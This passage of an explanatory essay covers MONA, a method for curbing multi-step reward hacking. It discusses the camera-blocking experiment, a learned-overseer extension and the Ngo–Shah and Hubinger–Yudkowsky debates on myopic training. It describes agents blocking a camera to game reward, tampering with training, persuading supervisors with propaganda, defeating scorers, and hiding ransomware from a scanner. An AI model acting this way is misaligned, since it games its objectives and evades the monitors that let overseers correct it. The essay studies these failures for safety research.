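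Suppose the honest solution takes 6 moves, and the hack takes 16, with the first box going in on move 11. The honest solution earns 0.94 points and the hack earns 1.84. An agent that looks 8 moves ahead can see the honest reward but neither of the hack's rewards, so at the start it has no reason to block the camera. An agent that looks 16 moves ahead earns more by blocking it.

When Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it solved the task without hacking. As they lengthened the horizon, it hacked from more of the starting positions. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which it usually solved the task without hacking.

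Removing the approval made the task harder to learn, but the agent hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. In another version, where blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons became safe. Designers of a real system couldn't rely on this, because they wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

MONA might have worked only because the agent never discovered the hack. To test this, the researchers started with an agent that always hacked and trained it with MONA. The agent stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch took. They reported the best of three runs and said the other two were similar. The result is encouraging for developers who might want to correct a model after long-horizon training, but the agent was a small neural network in a grid world with perfect approval.

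### Replacing perfect approval with a learned overseer

In the camera experiment, the researchers calculated approval from a policy already known to behave well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when a learned overseer provides the approval instead.

Heath first examined the data released with the original experiment. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it hacked in none and did what the designers intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm what the released data contain, but Heath didn't get them by independently repeating the training.

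For the new experiments, Heath trained one simple model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best learned overseer produced an agent that never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result isn't strong evidence that learned approval is safe. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one random seed. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. With more training, the agent might have become competent, started hacking, or both. The learned overseer also needed labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise a hack.

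Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more complicated setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. Under ordinary training the agents sometimes tried this strategy but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helped. The team also found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work with language models in more realistic settings. They said they would like to see tests on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to hack.

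### How much must the overseer foresee?

Richard Ngo set out the main arguments against myopic training in 2020, and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied to them. Ngo's practical objection is that predicting results is much harder than recognising them. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor can wait to reward the agent until the reply shows whether the email worked. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Ngo thought building AlphaGo this way would have taken years or decades longer, because the supervisor would have had to understand the value of every move instead of seeing who won.

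Shah replied that somebody has to predict the long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a century to rate an action. He would rather have a person do this with the agent's help than rely on an agent that may have a different idea of what is good. Ngo agreed that plans lasting decades require predictions, but pointed out that many results arrive within minutes, weeks or months.

Ngo also argued that myopic training isn't inherently safer, because a designer can convert any approval function into an ordinary reward function with the same best policy. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, the equivalent reward is

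R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 4, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. An ordinary agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 3.6, to this reward and gets 5. It therefore prefers the same actions as a myopic agent that maximizes approval, and both may have to reason about the distant future to choose them.

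This equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process, as it would by tampering. If an agent can raise its feedback at certain steps, long-horizon training encourages it to reach those steps, while myopic training doesn't systematically do so. Ngo accepted this but doubted that it would matter in practice. He thought an agent was very unlikely to find a way to alter its training code through random actions, so an agent that altered the code would already have wanted to. However, language models don't explore at random. OpenAI has since reported agents that broke out of their tasks during training and received reward for it, although the agents in the two rewarded cases described earlier didn't alter the training code.

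Human supervisors are easier to influence than code. Ngo imagined a myopic agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict how the novel will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, the propaganda may persuade the supervisor, who then approves the paragraph. Ngo doubted that a supervisor with less detailed predictions could judge other complex plans, such as building a rocket, where the choice of an early part may depend on details that matter months later.

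Shah's main defence was that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in reward. He gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to drive in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person who judged each move would not have approved of the circling. More generally, a small mistake in a reward function can make it worthwhile for an agent to seize power, but approval rarely encourages this unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

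Ngo didn't think the comparison was fair. If a supervisor approves of actions that should lead to more berries, the agent will still learn to acquire whatever helps it collect berries. A supervisor who noticed the agent seizing power could withhold approval, but could also penalise it under ordinary rewards. Alex Turner sided with Shah and pointed out that, under myopic training, many separate judgements would have to combine to produce a dangerous plan.

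By the end, they had narrowed their main disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could if the overseer was more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He expected little advantage from myopic training if the agent was more capable than its overseer. He also agreed with Ngo that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic cognition.

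Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole attempt before approving its individual actions. Ngo replied that this would again reward multi-step manipulation, and MONA later adopted the restriction Ngo had argued for. The experiment with the frozen model supports Ngo, because using later results as approval brought the hacking back.

### Can a myopic system solve a far-sighted problem?

Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, had a similar dispute about myopic cognition. Hubinger proposed a system whose only goal would be to imitate a safe but far-sighted process. His main example was the person described earlier, who could consult many copies of themselves. The system would reason about the distant future only to work out what the process would answer.

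Another participant in the discussion summarised Yudkowsky's objection as two claims: that any action powerful enough to prevent a disaster from advanced AI requires far-sighted planning, and that a myopic system can't solve a difficult far-sighted problem. Hubinger accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He said a myopic system could use prediction, deduction and search like any other, and what mattered was that it would have no reason to deceive people.

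A critic trying to represent Yudkowsky's position replied that Hubinger had moved the problem without solving it. An accurate imitation of the far-sighted process would include any deception the process would engage in, and an imitation too rough to pick up deception would probably lose the planning ability that made the process useful. Hubinger answered that designers should choose a process that wouldn't deceive them. They would still need the imitation because the process itself would be far too slow to run.

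Yudkowsky objected in the thread that nobody will be able to make accurate enough copies of a trustworthy person in time. He expected imperfect copies to become lethal if people used them for vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that ordinary imitation wouldn't be safe, because training might produce a system that behaved like the person while having a different goal. He thought the hardest part of his plan was training a system to have the right goal. He also conceded that his main example was probably not capable enough, and suggested more powerful goals.

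MONA avoids part of this dispute because the agent doesn't have to imitate its overseer. But the system still needs foresight, which in MONA comes mainly from the overseer. If the overseer can't tell which actions lead towards a distant goal, the agent gets no useful guidance. If the overseer relies on a more powerful AI to judge this, they have to trust that AI's foresight.

### When judging the next step is enough

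An overseer may not need to foresee everything, because an agent that repeatedly takes the step the overseer rates best can outperform the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an idealised case. Suppose an expert's usual choice has an expected score of 6, and the expert correctly estimates that a different choice, followed by their usual behaviour, would score 8. An agent rewarded according to these estimates makes the better choice at this step and at every later one. It must do at least as well as the expert, and usually does better if the expert's habits are imperfect.

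Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible policy if the approval were ideal, meaning that it matched the true expected reward for each action. But an overseer who could provide such approval would already know the value of every action under that policy. The proof also measures success by the environment's reward, which may be flawed.

In practice, an overseer's approval doesn't have to be perfectly accurate if later steps can correct earlier mistakes. One reader asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, and worried that the agent would learn actions that impressed its judges without getting anything done. The MONA team replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page. The overseer can see what has happened so far, so they should next approve going back and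 then choosing the right link. The agent might be inefficient, but it would still book the table.

For this kind of task, the team would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which it thought was safe and would probably prevent many simple mistakes. It suggested that one step could include perhaps 100 small actions, so that people wouldn't have to judge every click. For longer tasks, one of the researchers proposed that AI systems could debate which step was better until a human rater was convinced. The rater would prefer several understandable steps to one large step they couldn't follow.

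These suggestions work best for tasks in which progress is visible and mistakes are easy to undo. An overseer can usually tell whether a click brings a booking closer, but may find it much harder to tell whether an experiment will lead to a discovery, or whether an early design decision will cause a program to fail months later. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that successive steps could even work against one another if the overseer judged them badly enough.

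### Whether developers should use MONA now

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected it to make agents look worse on the available measures, and thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. In the discussion of their post, they said there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, especially of the multi-step kind. That judgement now looks dated, because METR's later tests found frequent cheating, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat a scorer.

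These incidents strengthen the case for trying MONA, but they don't show that it would be practical. The incidents involved agents that took many actions over hours or days, whereas MONA's language-model experiments had two steps. The core MONA team had moved on to other work by the time it answered questions about the post, and hoped others would continue the research.

Developers already use something close to MONA when they train a chatbot on human ratings of single replies, because the rater usually judges the reply without seeing what it leads to. MONA extends this approach to tasks with many steps and can combine the ratings with rewards from the environment. One reader asked why, if MONA worked well enough, companies hadn't already used it to train agents that operate computers. A member of the MONA team declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but thought no AI laboratory was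 so efficient that its failure to use a method showed the method was bad.

The researchers would improve monitoring before using MONA. Like METR, however, they warn against training a model on the monitor's results. They imagine an agent that is supposed to make money and starts sending ransomware, which a simple scanner would catch. But if training penalised the agent whenever the scanner raised an alarm, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval unless the overseer saw some use for it.

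The researchers compare this to antibiotic resistance. They would therefore consider MONA even for current systems when developers can't tolerate a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.
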